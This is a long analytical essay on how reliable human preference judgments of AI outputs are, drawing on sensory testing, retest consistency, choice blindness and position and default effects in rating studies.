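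Given two glasses of distilled water and one of tap water, people chose the tap water as their favourite more consistently than they identified it as the odd one out (a triangle test). Geelhoed, MacRae and Ennis (1994), in *Preference gives more consistent judgments than oddity*, showed that this difference came from the questions, although some researchers had concluded that people are more sensitive when judging what they like. Picking a favourite from three works like a 3-AFC test, in which the rater looks for the strongest impression. When Geelhoed and colleagues changed the preference question to require the same kind of comparison as the triangle test, the advantage disappeared. A model in which everyone had the same d-prime and a quarter of people preferred distilled water fitted all their data very well. So someone can fail a triangle test and still have a real preference between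 the same two products.

Combining the questions can also change the preferences. In a triadic preference test, people taste three samples, two of them identical, and say which they prefer. The original method drops anyone who reports a preference between the identical samples. Yoon, Kim and Lee (2020), in *Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference tests*, gave 256 people orange juices that were easily confused and expected to be about equally liked. People tended to reject whichever sample differed most from the other two. A product could therefore lose just because the researcher served one cup of it and two of its rival. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the triadic test is invalid unless people do it more than once.

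In *Duo-Trio Difference-Preference Test with Two Replications* (2015), 208 people tasted a reference sample of fermented milk, decided which of two other samples matched it, and stated a preference. They did this twice, once with each product as the reference. People tended to prefer the sample they thought matched the reference. To handle this bias, the analysis treated anyone whose preference changed with the reference as having no preference. Adding the preference question didn't make people worse at telling the samples apart, and they did better when the reference was the product they preferred.

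Lam and colleagues tried a four-sample test in which neither product is the odd one out and the repeated samples show whether a person's answers are consistent. The same 90 people also did the triadic and identical-pair tests, and the sweeter drink and the saltier chips came out ahead in all three. In preliminary results, however, the lead was significant only in the paired test for the drinks and the triadic test for the chips.

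Individual answers were far less dependable. Even people who were consistent within the triadic or four-sample test often gave a different preference in another test. Some were probably consistent by luck, and the test formats may have led people to different answers. Lam and colleagues suggest relying on combined results when differences are small. I agree, because one person gives too few answers to show what they really prefer.

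### Counting only the discriminators

Many researchers would still like to remove guessers before counting votes. The simplest method is to keep only people who pass a triangle test, but a third of guessers pass by chance. If 30 percent of people can always tell A from B, and 80 percent of those prefer A, then 53 in 100 people pass, and 23 of them are guessers. A gets 67 percent of the votes among everyone who passes, well below the 80 percent among people who can tell the options apart.

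If raters must answer correctly twice, only one in nine guessers passes, and A's share rises to 74 percent. *Taste Tests* proposes other changes to the tasks that make lucky guesses much rarer without raising the cost, though they may make the tasks somewhat harder.

People who get both triangle tests right may still be no better than the rest. According to *Triangle Taste Tests*, one can check this by comparing the number of people who got one test right with the number who got none right. Guessers are equally likely to get one right or none right (4/9 each). Suppose 100 people get 42 percent of their tests right overall. If 13 of them can always tell the options apart and the others guess, about 39 will get one right and 39 none. If all 100 have the same 42 percent chance on each test, about 49 will get one right and 34 none, and the 18 or so who got both right were lucky. The paper uses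 this information to give more weight in a later preference vote to people who can probably tell the options apart.

The preference votes can also be used to check whether passing a triangle test identifies discriminators. If it does, people who pass should favour A more than people who fail. In the example with 30 percent discriminators, A would get 67 percent of the votes among those who pass and 50 percent among those who fail. If everyone is equally able to tell the options apart, the two groups should vote alike, and excluding those who fail only makes the study smaller.

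When raters judge the same pair more than once, researchers can instead drop everyone who changes their choice. Moody reports that across 119 product tests, this made a sample of 250 as precise as one of 375 on average, and 13 more differences became significant. The figures come from a market-research firm's own files, and some of the additional differences could be false positives.

In the oatmeal example, A leads by 24 votes in the first round, both among all 250 people and among the 170 who were consistent. Dividing the lead by the square root of the number of votes gives 1.5 with the switchers included and 1.8 without them, which is significant at the 90 percent level.

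The gain comes from asking twice, though, and the researcher can get it without dropping anyone. The researcher can score each person +1 for picking A twice, −1 for picking B twice and 0 for switching. The lead is still 24, the switchers add nothing to the noise, and the test again gives 1.8 with all 250 people included. Asking 500 people once would do better, giving about 2.1 with the same percentages. Asking twice makes sense when new raters are hard to find or when the researcher wants to estimate *D*.

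Dropping raters who switch their answers also changes the reported percentage. A's share is 55 percent among all raters, 57 percent among consistent raters and an estimated 63 percent among those who can tell the options apart. The 57 percent figure does not describe a useful group, because nearly half of the consistent raters are guessers who were consistent by chance. Wilke and colleagues recommend keeping inconsistent answers in the analysis to avoid distorting the pattern of preferences.

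There may be no clear line between discriminators and guessers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared how much each rater's answers varied within a theme with how much random answers would vary. Most raters' answers varied less than random ones, but the raters did not form separate groups of good and bad. With enough repeated comparisons, the models in Linander's *Analyzing Product and Individual Differences in Sensory Discrimination Testing* (2018) can account for differences in ability without classifying each rater as a discriminator or a guesser.

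### Is an unsteady preference still a preference?

Many economists would object to treating inconsistent answers as guesses. In random utility theory, which includes the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models, each choice a person makes is noisy. Under this theory, someone who picks A in 59 percent of repeated choices has a weak preference for A.

In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between lotteries with different prizes and odds. They used 20 pairs of lotteries to estimate how much each person valued different prizes. On 37 other pairs, people changed their answers more often when the two lotteries were close in estimated value. They could read the prizes and odds, so they presumably knew that the lotteries differed and switched because they were uncertain which one was better.

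Some people may switch deliberately. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) describes an experiment in which 71 percent of people gave different answers to a question repeated several times in a row, although the researchers had told them it was the same question. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues doubt that a taste for randomness explains most inconsistency. When they let 221 participants pay to have a coin toss decide, participants did so only 4.5 percent of the time, and 165 never did. Either way, it is wrong to assume, as in the oatmeal calculation, that everyone who switches failed to notice a difference.

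Retest agreement can sometimes show that the objection is right. If every rater had the same 59 percent chance of picking A each time, agreement would be 52 percent (0.59² + 0.41²). That is too low for the mixture model, in which preferences are steady and guesses split evenly. For A to get 59 percent of the vote under that model, at least 18 percent of judgments must rest on a perceived difference, the minimum being reached when all of those favour A. Agreement must then be at least 59 percent. If observed agreement were 52 percent, many raters would probably have a weak, noisy preference. At 65 percent, either account could be true.

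A weak preference is still real, and it should count when a developer wants to know which output people will choose more often. But random utility theory predicts the same choices for a rater who perceives no difference and one who perceives a difference but doesn't care about it, so a developer who wants to know whether users would notice a change still has to test whether raters can tell the outputs apart.

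The theory also needs an assumption about the distribution of the noise to infer what someone values from their choices. A person might value B slightly more on average but still pick A in 59 percent of trials if the noise usually favours A a little and occasionally favours B a lot. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that response times can replace this assumption. This will be harder with long chatbot answers because raters spend most of the time reading.

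## Do raters stand by their choices?

The same person rarely rates the same AI output twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, so most preference datasets cannot show how often people change their minds. In the few studies that allow a comparison, raters switched a good deal, often between outputs that any reader could tell apart.

### The same pairs three days later

The most direct evidence comes from a small part of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, published in October 2026. People compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, one with access to notes about the person's life and habits and one without. Raters used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier ratings. They preferred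 the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent.

| First answer | Same side again | Retest agreement | Discrimination share by the retest formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% | 17% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% | 48% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% | 36% |

The last column uses the formula for even guessing, *D* = 2*R* − 1. People who had called an answer "slightly better" repeated their choice only a little more often than they would have by tossing a coin. The researchers therefore tested their reward model only on "much better" answers. This may be sensible, but a gap as large as the one between 17 of 29 and 34 of 46 would arise by chance about one time in six.

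The overall estimate of 36 percent is very rough. With 75 comparisons, the margin of error on the retest agreement gives a discrimination share of about 14 to 55 percent. The real uncertainty is larger, since one or two erratic people in a group of ten could change the result considerably.

The tie option also complicates the calculation. In all 75 comparisons, raters first preferred one side but could answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as disagreement. In the main study, people called 18 percent of pairs a tie. If guessers choose a tie at that rate, they repeat their first choice 41 percent of the time instead of 50, and the estimated discrimination share rises from 36 to 46 percent.

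A more basic problem is that the formula treats everyone who switched as having guessed, which is hard to believe here. A language model had ranked 100 candidate pairs for each person, and the researchers kept the 15 with the most substantial differences. Anyone who read both answers in one pair from the main study would notice the difference. The user had asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. One answer proposed noon to 2 p.m. because the user was usually most productive then, while the other recommended late morning or early afternoon as a time when many people focus well.

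If every rater noticed every difference and picked their usual favourite 80 percent of the time, agreement would also be 68 percent (0.8² + 0.2²). For these pairs, that is more plausible than raters seeing no difference in almost two thirds of comparisons. The 68 percent is useful evidence of how steady raters' preferences were, but very weak evidence of whether they could tell the answers apart.

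### Different scores for identical exchanges

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM, a public dataset in which people score chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. They found 44 pairs of scores in which one person had rated the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. The rater who scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 also comes from this dataset.

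They then read the exchanges and judged what caused each gap. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, mostly greetings, thanks and plain facts, because they could not think of a preference that would explain the scores. They attributed another 14 to "constructed preferences", which people build on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, one person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater was thinking about. Four cases looked like careless rating. In one, the chatbot had merely repeated the user's question, and the same person scored that reply 47 one time and 1 the other. The last case seemed to reflect a real but unsettled political view.

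The 25 cases are 57 percent of the large gaps. The researchers selected only exchanges with inconsistent scores, so, as they acknowledge, their results can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

There is no reliable figure for how often raters contradicted themselves. Of 683 pairs of scores for very similar prompts, 136 (20 percent) differed by at least 15 points. The prompts were identical in 135 of those 136 pairs, but the replies were also identical in only 65. So in about half of the apparent inconsistencies, the rater had scored two different replies, which may have deserved different scores.

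The classification is also partly circular. The researchers called a case a non-attitude when the exchange seemed to give people nothing to have a preference about, so all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries unsurprisingly ended up in that group.

Some of the changes may reflect how people used the scale. A rater who likes a greeting equally on two days might give it 50 points on one day because it is unremarkable, and 100 on the other because nothing is wrong with it. Pairwise preference ratings largely avoid this problem because the rater judges both options at once, by the same standard. The score of 10 is harder to explain this way.

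### The same request in different words

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues chose three pairs of requests that they judged to be equivalent apart from wording, and compared the scores that the same person gave to both requests in a pair. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71 percent of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17 percent.

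Raters' consistency varied a lot by topic. Only 5 percent of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart to two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. For two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, 22 percent did, and for two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24 percent did. One rater gave one of the reactor requests 100 points and the other 0.

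A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some raters may have seen differences in meaning that the researcher thought unimportant. For example, raters gave an average of 80 points to a reactor request that mentioned "ignoring alarms" and 65 to its counterpart about how to "maximize reactor power output", which sounds a little more like ordinary engineering.

Four other pairs differed in substance, and the researchers decided in advance which request was worse. In 8 percent of cases, raters scored the milder request more than 15 points higher. One person gave 100 points to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 points to a more graphic version. The researchers interpret such reversals as signs of non-attitudes, but misreading a prompt or accidentally entering the wrong score would look the same in the data.

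Inconsistent raters distort results most if their scores are biased in the same direction, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they are. They measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy. The less variable half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the more variable raters changed the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6 percent of prompts.

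However, this measure does not show whether raters would change their answers. Suppose one rater calls every request about self-harm dangerous, while another distinguishes a question about keeping someone safe from a request for instructions. The second rater's scores vary more within the theme, even if both raters would repeat their own scores exactly next week. Filtering out the second rater raises the average harm score.

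The researchers also simulated panels of five raters. When they drew panels only from the less variable half of the raters, the majority flipped for 17 prompts compared with panels drawn from all raters. When they drew only from the more variable half, it flipped for 11. Some borderline prompts would flip even if the half were chosen at random. The 18.6 percent is good evidence that the majority depends on who does the rating, but much weaker evidence that variable answers distort it.

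### Would people notice if their choice was reversed?

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly reversed some of the raters' choices. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public dataset by Anthropic. Ten of the choices were each followed by a page that showed one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four of the ten pages showed the answer the person had rejected.

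People objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials (9 percent), and 39 of the 50 people never objected.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues used faces to demonstrate choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been switched. As Wu recounts, they secretly replaced the face a person had chosen with the rejected one, and people noticed at the time in only 13 percent of cases. People gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. In a later experiment that reversed people's stated moral opinions, they noticed between a third and a half of the reversals.

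The results for faces and chatbot answers are similar, but neither shows that people couldn't tell the options apart. Anyone can see that the faces belong to different people when both are in view. People miss the difference later, when they see only one face and have to compare it with their memory of the other.

Wu's participants had the same difficulty. The page showed only the rejected answer, with no label showing which of the two it was. To catch the swap, a person had to remember the chosen answer, read the new page carefully and be willing to say it was wrong. Someone who noticed might have assumed they had clicked the wrong button. The page did not ask whether this was the answer they had chosen, and Wu counted a swap as detected only if the person mentioned it in their written reason.

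The written reasons give some idea of what happened. Wu had language models compare each reason with both answers, then checked the results by hand.

| What the written reason matched | Swapped trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| The answer the person had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The rejected answer on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Neither answer in particular | 71 | 35.5% |

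The 42 cases in the third row are the clearest examples of choice blindness. One person had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by linking the name to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the person praised it as "specific and accurate".

In the 69 cases in the second row, by contrast, people apparently remembered something that set their choice apart, so they had perceived a difference. One person wrote that the answer "went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do", which was true of the chosen answer but not of the one on the page. These people either did not read the page closely or let the mistake pass.

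The sorting may contain errors, because both answers in a pair respond to the same question and a vague reason can match the wrong one by accident. Participants also wrote 300 reasons in trials without a swap, and sorting those the same way would show how often a reason seems to match an answer that wasn't on the page.

In a questionnaire at the end, nine people who had never objected described the swapping. Including the 11 who had objected at least once, 40 percent of participants showed some awareness of it. Many participants may also have had only weak preferences to remember. Participants agreed with the dataset's original labels in just 56 percent of comparisons, which suggests that many pairs were close.

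An experiment with AI judges shows how a rater can compare two answers and still lose track of which one they chose. Wu asked 15 language models to choose between answers, then calmly told them they had preferred the other one. When the models' choices and reasons were still in the conversation, nine of them accepted the false statement in at most 1.5 percent of trials. When the conversation contained the choice but not the reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted it in 52 percent of trials, up from 1.5 percent. Six models still rejected the false statement nearly every time without their reasons.

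Wu argues that the reason people stay silent doesn't matter to a developer, because the recorded label is the same either way. But the 91 percent is not an error rate for preference labels, because an ordinary rating site records the click and doesn't swap the answers afterwards. The experiment casts more doubt on checking raters' choices by asking for their reasons. When people missed a swap, their explanations were as long as those they gave for choices they had actually made, and took as much time to write. A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence that the person had that reason when choosing.

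### Steady averages from unsteady answers

Group results can be very stable even when individuals often change their answers. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied where people would rather see an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. In 258 conversations, they placed an advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Raters compared two placements at a time and could call a tie. The researchers scored each position from these votes using a Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties and presentation order.

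To check how stable the scores were, the researchers randomly split the conversations in half 100 times, each time correlating the scores calculated from the two halves. After a standard correction for using only half the data, the correlation for overall preference was 0.975 when the advertisements carried a "Sponsored" label and 0.966 when they did not.

These split-half reliability figures are close to the maximum of 1, but they do not show that individual raters were consistent. The dataset has only one judgment per comparison on each question, so it cannot show whether anyone would answer the same way again. The researchers split the data by conversation, not by rater, so the same people could contribute to both halves. The paper gives the number of raters as 12 in one place and about 30 in another. Each correlation is also based on just four scores, and one position (before the answer)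 was clearly unpopular.

The correction that Ai and colleagues used, the Spearman-Brown formula, also helps explain why the reliability is so high. If the scores from one conversation have a reliability of *ρ₁*, the reliability of an average over *k* conversations is

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\,\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\,\rho_1}$$

For *k* = 258 and a reliability of 0.966, *ρ₁* is only about 0.10. This figure is rough because Bradley-Terry scores are not simple averages, but it shows that a single conversation can be a very poor guide to which positions people prefer, even though a few hundred together are an excellent one.

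Raters' choices probably varied a good deal. For unlabelled advertisements, the most popular position, late in the answer, scored 0.352, and the least popular, before the answer, scored 0.132. Ignoring presentation order, the model predicts that even in this most lopsided comparison, only 73 percent of people who choose one of the two would prefer the late position (0.352 / (0.352 + 0.132)). Between the late position and the end, which scored 0.281, the predicted split is 56 to 44.

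A group's overall preference can be stable even when individual choices are not. Suppose 1,000 people compare two outputs, and each picks A with a probability of 60 percent every time. If they repeat the comparison, each person has only a 52 percent chance of giving the same answer again. But A's share of the votes will be between 57 and 63 percent in about 95 of 100 rounds, and A will almost always win. A's share would be just as stable if 200 people always chose A and the other 800 guessed.

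Group averages can also hide large individual changes. The average harm scores for the two PluriHarms questions about weaknesses in an app were 48 and 49, but more than a fifth of raters changed their scores by over 30 points. The averages were close because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. The changes for the reactor requests did not cancel out, and the average moved by 15 points. If a change in wording pushes most people the same way, adding raters will measure the shift more precisely but won't remove it.

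Small tendencies that barely help predict an individual's choices can also affect group rankings. *The State of HUMAINE* describes a large study by Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research. Age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1 percent of the differences in how individuals judged chatbots. Yet DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's flagship Qwen model ranked three to four places higher on average in the United States than in Britain. Many chatbots had nearly equal scores, so a slight preference among thousands of people was enough to change their order.

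### Stated reasons and close calls

In the same study, people talked to two anonymous chatbots and said which they preferred. By June 2026, Prolific had more than 50,000 votes for one chatbot over the other and tried to predict them from the conversations. The best methods predicted about 66 percent of the votes correctly, and adjusting the methods made almost no difference. Clear wins were easy to predict, but in close calls the two chatbots looked alike on everything Prolific could measure.

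When Prolific gave an AI judge the rater's own reasoning from earlier comparisons, the judge's accuracy changed by only about one percentage point. The earlier reasons could still be true, since a person may prefer one answer because it cites sources and the next because it is friendlier.

Prolific also showed a language model which side raters had chosen and asked it to explain why. The company turned the explanations into a list of features, such as whether an answer commits to a recommendation, and scored the conversations on these features with the winner hidden. Adding the features made the predictions 1.4 percentage points worse, even though the explanations had sounded convincing. Because a model wrote the explanations, this result is weak evidence about the raters' own reasons.

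People were more consistent in how they judged. Prolific grouped votes by whether the ratings for qualities such as task performance and trust agreed with the overall choice. People who had shown one pattern were on average 2.7 times as likely as chance to show it again, even with different chatbots and topics. Using their history also improved predictions of whether they would pick a winner or call a tie, from 0.56 to between 0.65 and 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This fits the threshold model of ties, if the threshold varies from person to person.

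Prolific does not conclude that the unpredictable third of the votes were guesses: "We are not claiming it's noise." These people may have had steady preferences that the company's methods could not detect, or they might have chosen differently on another day. Prolific says that only a study in which the same people repeat the same comparisons could distinguish between these possibilities, and it had not yet run one.

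Such a study would show how much predictions could improve. Someone who knew each person's usual favourite could predict their choices at least as often as people repeat them, provided that people aren't repeating a choice because they remember it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 74 percent of their "much better" choices, and the reward model predicted 73 percent of such choices. If all the inconsistency came from guessing, the model would already be near its limit. If people noticed every difference but sometimes changed their minds, a perfect predictor could reach about 85 percent. If Prolific's raters repeated 80 percent of their choices, its predictors could gain at least 14 percentage points of accuracy by capturing the raters' preferences better.

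## How do order and default answers move the choice?

A rater who has no reason to prefer either output still has to choose one, and the page layout can affect which. The best-known evidence that position matters comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left.

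The interviewers then asked people why they had chosen that pair, and nobody mentioned its position. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone said no, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. The finding was accidental, because the study had started as a failed attempt to influence people through the smell of the garments. Nisbett and Wilson took the denials as a sign that people often can't report what influenced their choice, but acknowledged that some may have wanted to avoid looking foolish.

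The sample was small. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* (Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani) quotes the shares from left to right as 12, 17, 31 and 40 percent, which would be 6, 9, 16 and 21 people. If position made no difference, a split this uneven would occur only about once in 70 attempts, so position probably did matter. But the famous ratio of rightmost to leftmost choices is based on only the 27 people who chose one of those two pairs, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 10.

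Later studies agree that position affects choice but disagree on which position people favour. One team found the rightward bias with athletic socks only when shoppers were short of time. *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation* (Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues, 2006) found it in only one spatial arrangement. In a Californian study, supermarket shoppers tended to take identical products from the middle of the shelf. When Nakajima and colleagues repeated that study in Japan, shoppers slightly favoured the right. Where a product filled two rows, they took 54 percent of the items from the right-hand one.

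Bar-Hillel's review *Location, Location, Location* concludes that a preference for options in the middle is the most common result, but that options at the beginning, the end or both can also have an advantage. Researchers running a preference study therefore have to measure the effect with their own page layout and raters rather than apply a correction from the literature.

### Why close options are most exposed

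Suppose that coming first makes an output seem better by a fixed amount *b*, in the same units as d-prime. If raters like A more than B by a distance δ and A comes first, then

$$P(\text{A wins when first}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta + b}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

With a *b* of 0.25, a quarter of the noise in a single impression, the results are as follows.

| Distance δ | A's share without an order effect | A's share when first | Gain in points |
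|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 57% | 7 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 70% | 6 |
| 1 | 76% | 81% | 5 |
| 2 | 92% | 94% | 2 |

The boost only changes a choice when B seemed better by less than *b*. If A is much better, B rarely seems better, so the boost changes few choices. If a developer always puts the new version first and the two versions are equally good, the new one will get about 57 percent of the votes. With 1,000 raters, that would look like overwhelming evidence of an improvement.

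Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, distinguish two kinds of order effect. Someone with no preference may take whichever option comes first, which does no harm. Someone with a weak preference may be pushed into taking the worse option. In their example, one option is worth 5, the other is worth 5.1, and coming first adds 0.2. This person always takes the first option, just like someone who sees no difference, despite preferring the one worth 5.1. Their experiments were on language models, but the distinction applies equally to people.

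*The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (White and Peek, 2025) fits the idea that people rely on position when the options are similar. White and Peek paid 30 people to pick out images from the Hubble telescope that resembled a reference image. The computer placed the candidates at random, but reviewers tended to choose those nearest the reference on the page. This bias grew in the later phases, when the candidates were more alike. White and Peek suspect it arises when a reviewer decides that no candidate is better than another. Similarity may not be the only reason the bias grew, because the number of candidates also fell from 15 to 6 to 3 and the instructions changed after the first phase.

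### Order in time and place on the screen

"First" can mean the answer that a rater reads first or the answer on the left, and the two may have different effects. In Frijters's smell tests, people sniffed identical paper strips one after another, so the extra votes for the first strip were an effect of time. The stockings were all in view together, so position meant where they were in the row, though people may also have looked at them from left to right. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that shoppers hold off choosing until they have looked around, which would make the effect of being on the right an effect of being seen later.

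Most people who read English will start on the left of a two-column page, so an ordinary preference study measures the effect of being on the left and the effect of being read first together. The two effects could cancel out. If being on the left adds 0.25 and being read first subtracts 0.25, the left-hand answer will win half the time and the page will seem to have no order effect. The effect of being read first would then appear when the developer moved the study to a phone, where the answers are stacked and neither is on the left.

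A researcher can separate the effects of side and order by revealing one answer at a time and independently varying which side it is on and whether it appears first. This is easier with speech and music, since the listener can't hear both clips at once and the buttons can go anywhere. With long texts, people may go back and forth between the answers, so the order of appearance may not determine which one they read last before voting.

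### Human ratings of AI outputs

Human data on order effects in ratings of AI outputs are thin, and they do not all point the same way.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five people compared each pair of chatbot answers. They had to favour one answer unless both were too bad to judge. In the combined ratings, Response 2 was preferred in 41.6 percent of pairs and Response 1 in 36.5 percent. Most of this gap came from slight preferences, which favoured Response 2 in 18.5 percent of pairs and Response 1 in 14.8 percent. Stronger preferences were split almost evenly, at 23.1 and 21.7 percent.

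That is roughly what one would expect if raters with no clear favourite leaned towards the answer they read last. But Wang and colleagues note that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Raters also scored each answer separately for helpfulness, and Response 2 came out ahead by a similar margin. The same raters gave those scores with both answers in front of them, so order could have affected the scores too. Reversing the order of some pairs would have shown whether order or quality explained the lead.

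Where researchers randomised or swapped the positions, they found little sign of position bias. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people chose the second response almost exactly 50 percent of the time. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of chatbots in several languages, researchers repeated a tenth of the comparisons with the options swapped, and human answers were more than 90 percent consistent on average. Anyone choosing purely by position would have picked a different output after every swap, so position can have determined only a small share of those choices. However, raters in that study could decline to pick a winner, which left fewer choices that position could affect.

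AI judges show more clearly than people do that order matters more when the options are harder to tell apart. Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, asked five language models to choose between two answers, then swapped their order. Position hardly mattered when a supporting passage made the right answer clear, but its influence grew steeply as the researchers removed the evidence. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, collected more than 150,000 judgments from 15 AI judges and found that position bias depended strongly on the gap in quality. Across 27 runs in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), order decided between 8 and 84 percent of the items, with a median of 40 percent. People may well behave differently. In *Automated Concept Discovery*, on pairs where people's choices split evenly between the first and second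 responses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second more than 60 percent of the time.

### The answer that takes least effort

Default effects are shifts towards the answer that is easiest to give or already in place. Nakajima and colleagues describe an experiment that changed only the effort. Participants took items such as scissors and pens from shelves that each held four identical ones. A blood-pressure cuff, supposedly there for a different purpose, led them to reach with one hand. Those who used the right hand took the rightmost item 62 percent of the time and the leftmost 8 percent. Those who used the left took the leftmost 63 percent of the time and the rightmost 7 percent.

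Ease of reach seems to explain that result well, but probably not the stockings result, since people only had to name a pair. *Reachability Does Not Explain the Middle Preference*, a reply to a later review by Bar-Hillel, similarly argues that reach can't explain why people prefer the middle when they aren't physically taking anything. On a screen, the effort is mostly keystrokes, scrolling and reading.

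Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Copilot Arena*, built a code editor extension that shows programmers two ways of continuing their code, one above the other. The programmer presses Tab to accept the top suggestion or Shift and Tab together to accept the bottom one, and the tool counts this as a vote. Although the tool placed the two suggestions in random order, the top one won 86 percent of the 11,604 votes.

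Programmers took a median of 6 seconds to accept the top suggestion, so most were not pressing Tab by reflex, but they may have had time to read only one suggestion. Those who accepted the bottom suggestion took 9 seconds, and longer when the two were very similar. Similarity did not slow those who accepted the top one, which suggests that many of them read it, found it good enough and never compared it with the other.

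People also read the top suggestion first and need fewer keys to select it, so the 86 percent can't be attributed to any single cause. Reversing the keys for half the users would show how much the extra key matters. Habit may contribute too. In *Grounded Copilot* (2022), a study of programmers using an ordinary coding assistant, some assumed that the tool had ranked its suggestions and looked most closely at the first. This is a sensible way to save time when the tool does rank them.

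When both models wrote the same code, Copilot Arena displayed only one copy. If it had displayed both, the share of votes for the top copy would have directly measured the effect of position and effort, since nothing else would have influenced the choice.

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reuses these votes but keeps only those for the bottom suggestion, because people who accepted the top one may never have looked at the alternative. The remaining votes are probably more deliberate, but they aren't typical, because they come from cases where the top suggestion was bad enough to reject. The bottom suggestion also wins every remaining pair, so unless researchers shuffle the order within each pair, an AI judge that always chose the bottom one would get a perfect score.

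### The answer already in place

Effort can also favour a system that is already in use. Suppose users keep the current chatbot unless the new one seems better by more than a threshold τ. The new one then wins with probability

$$P(\text{switch}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta - \tau}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where δ is how much more people like it. With a τ of 1, a new version that is exactly as good as the old one would get 24 percent. A version that is better by 0.5, enough to win 64 percent of forced choices, would get only 36 percent. If the developer installed that better version first and let people ask for the old one back, only 14 percent would do so. The developer would see a clear majority for the old version in one study and a landslide for the new one in the other, though nobody's tastes had changed.

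A preselected answer on a rating form would work in the same way. The size of τ depends on the form and the raters. Researchers can estimate it by preselecting one side at random when both outputs come from the same system. If 76 percent of raters keep the preselected answer, τ is about 1.

The swapped choices in Wu's experiment worked something like a default because people had to object to correct them, but many may have stayed silent without noticing the swap. Copilot Arena is better evidence of how a default affects choices, since both options were on screen and choosing the alternative required only one extra key.

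### What counterbalancing can and cannot fix

The usual remedy for order effects is counterbalancing, showing A first to half the raters and B first to the other half. It works well against a small bias that all raters share. With a δ of 0.5 and a *b* of 0.25, A gets 70 percent of the votes when it is first and 57 percent when it is second. The average is 63.6 percent, close to the 63.8 percent A would get without an order effect.

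A large bias still pulls the average towards 50 percent. If *b* is 1.5, A gets 92 percent when first and 24 percent when second, and the average is 58 percent. A still wins, but its margin above 50 percent shrinks from 14 points to 8.

Copilot Arena probably has this problem. An 86 percent share for the top suggestion corresponds to a *b* of about 1.5 if the suggestions are equally good on average. The leaderboard scores place the best and worst of ten models so close together that the best should win only 55 percent of their meetings. Chi, Chen and colleagues calculated these scores with a Bradley-Terry model that has no term for position. Analysts can add one, γ, for the advantage of coming first:

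$$P(\text{A wins when first}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B + \gamma)}}$$

For an 86 percent share, γ is about 1.8. If the top position's advantage is a fixed boost of this size, the best model would beat the worst about 61 percent of the time with the position effect removed. But the share would also be 86 percent if 72 percent of voters took the top suggestion whatever it was and the rest ignored position. In that case, the best model would beat the worst about 70 percent of the time among the rest. We can't tell from the average alone which explanation is right.

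Raters can average near 50 percent without being undecided, because they may be choosing by position. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, describe a student who marks the first option on every question without reading it. An examiner who swaps the options on half the papers will record 50 percent for each option. They found the same pattern in language models. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" 20 times out of 20 in both orders, and so appeared to have no view when the two orders were averaged.

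Reporting A's share separately for each order would expose that student. Half the difference between the two shares is the order effect, and their average gives the preference margin. *AgentLens* (2026) splits an AI judge's scores the same way. But this method fails when raters have opposite habits, as the second row of the table shows.

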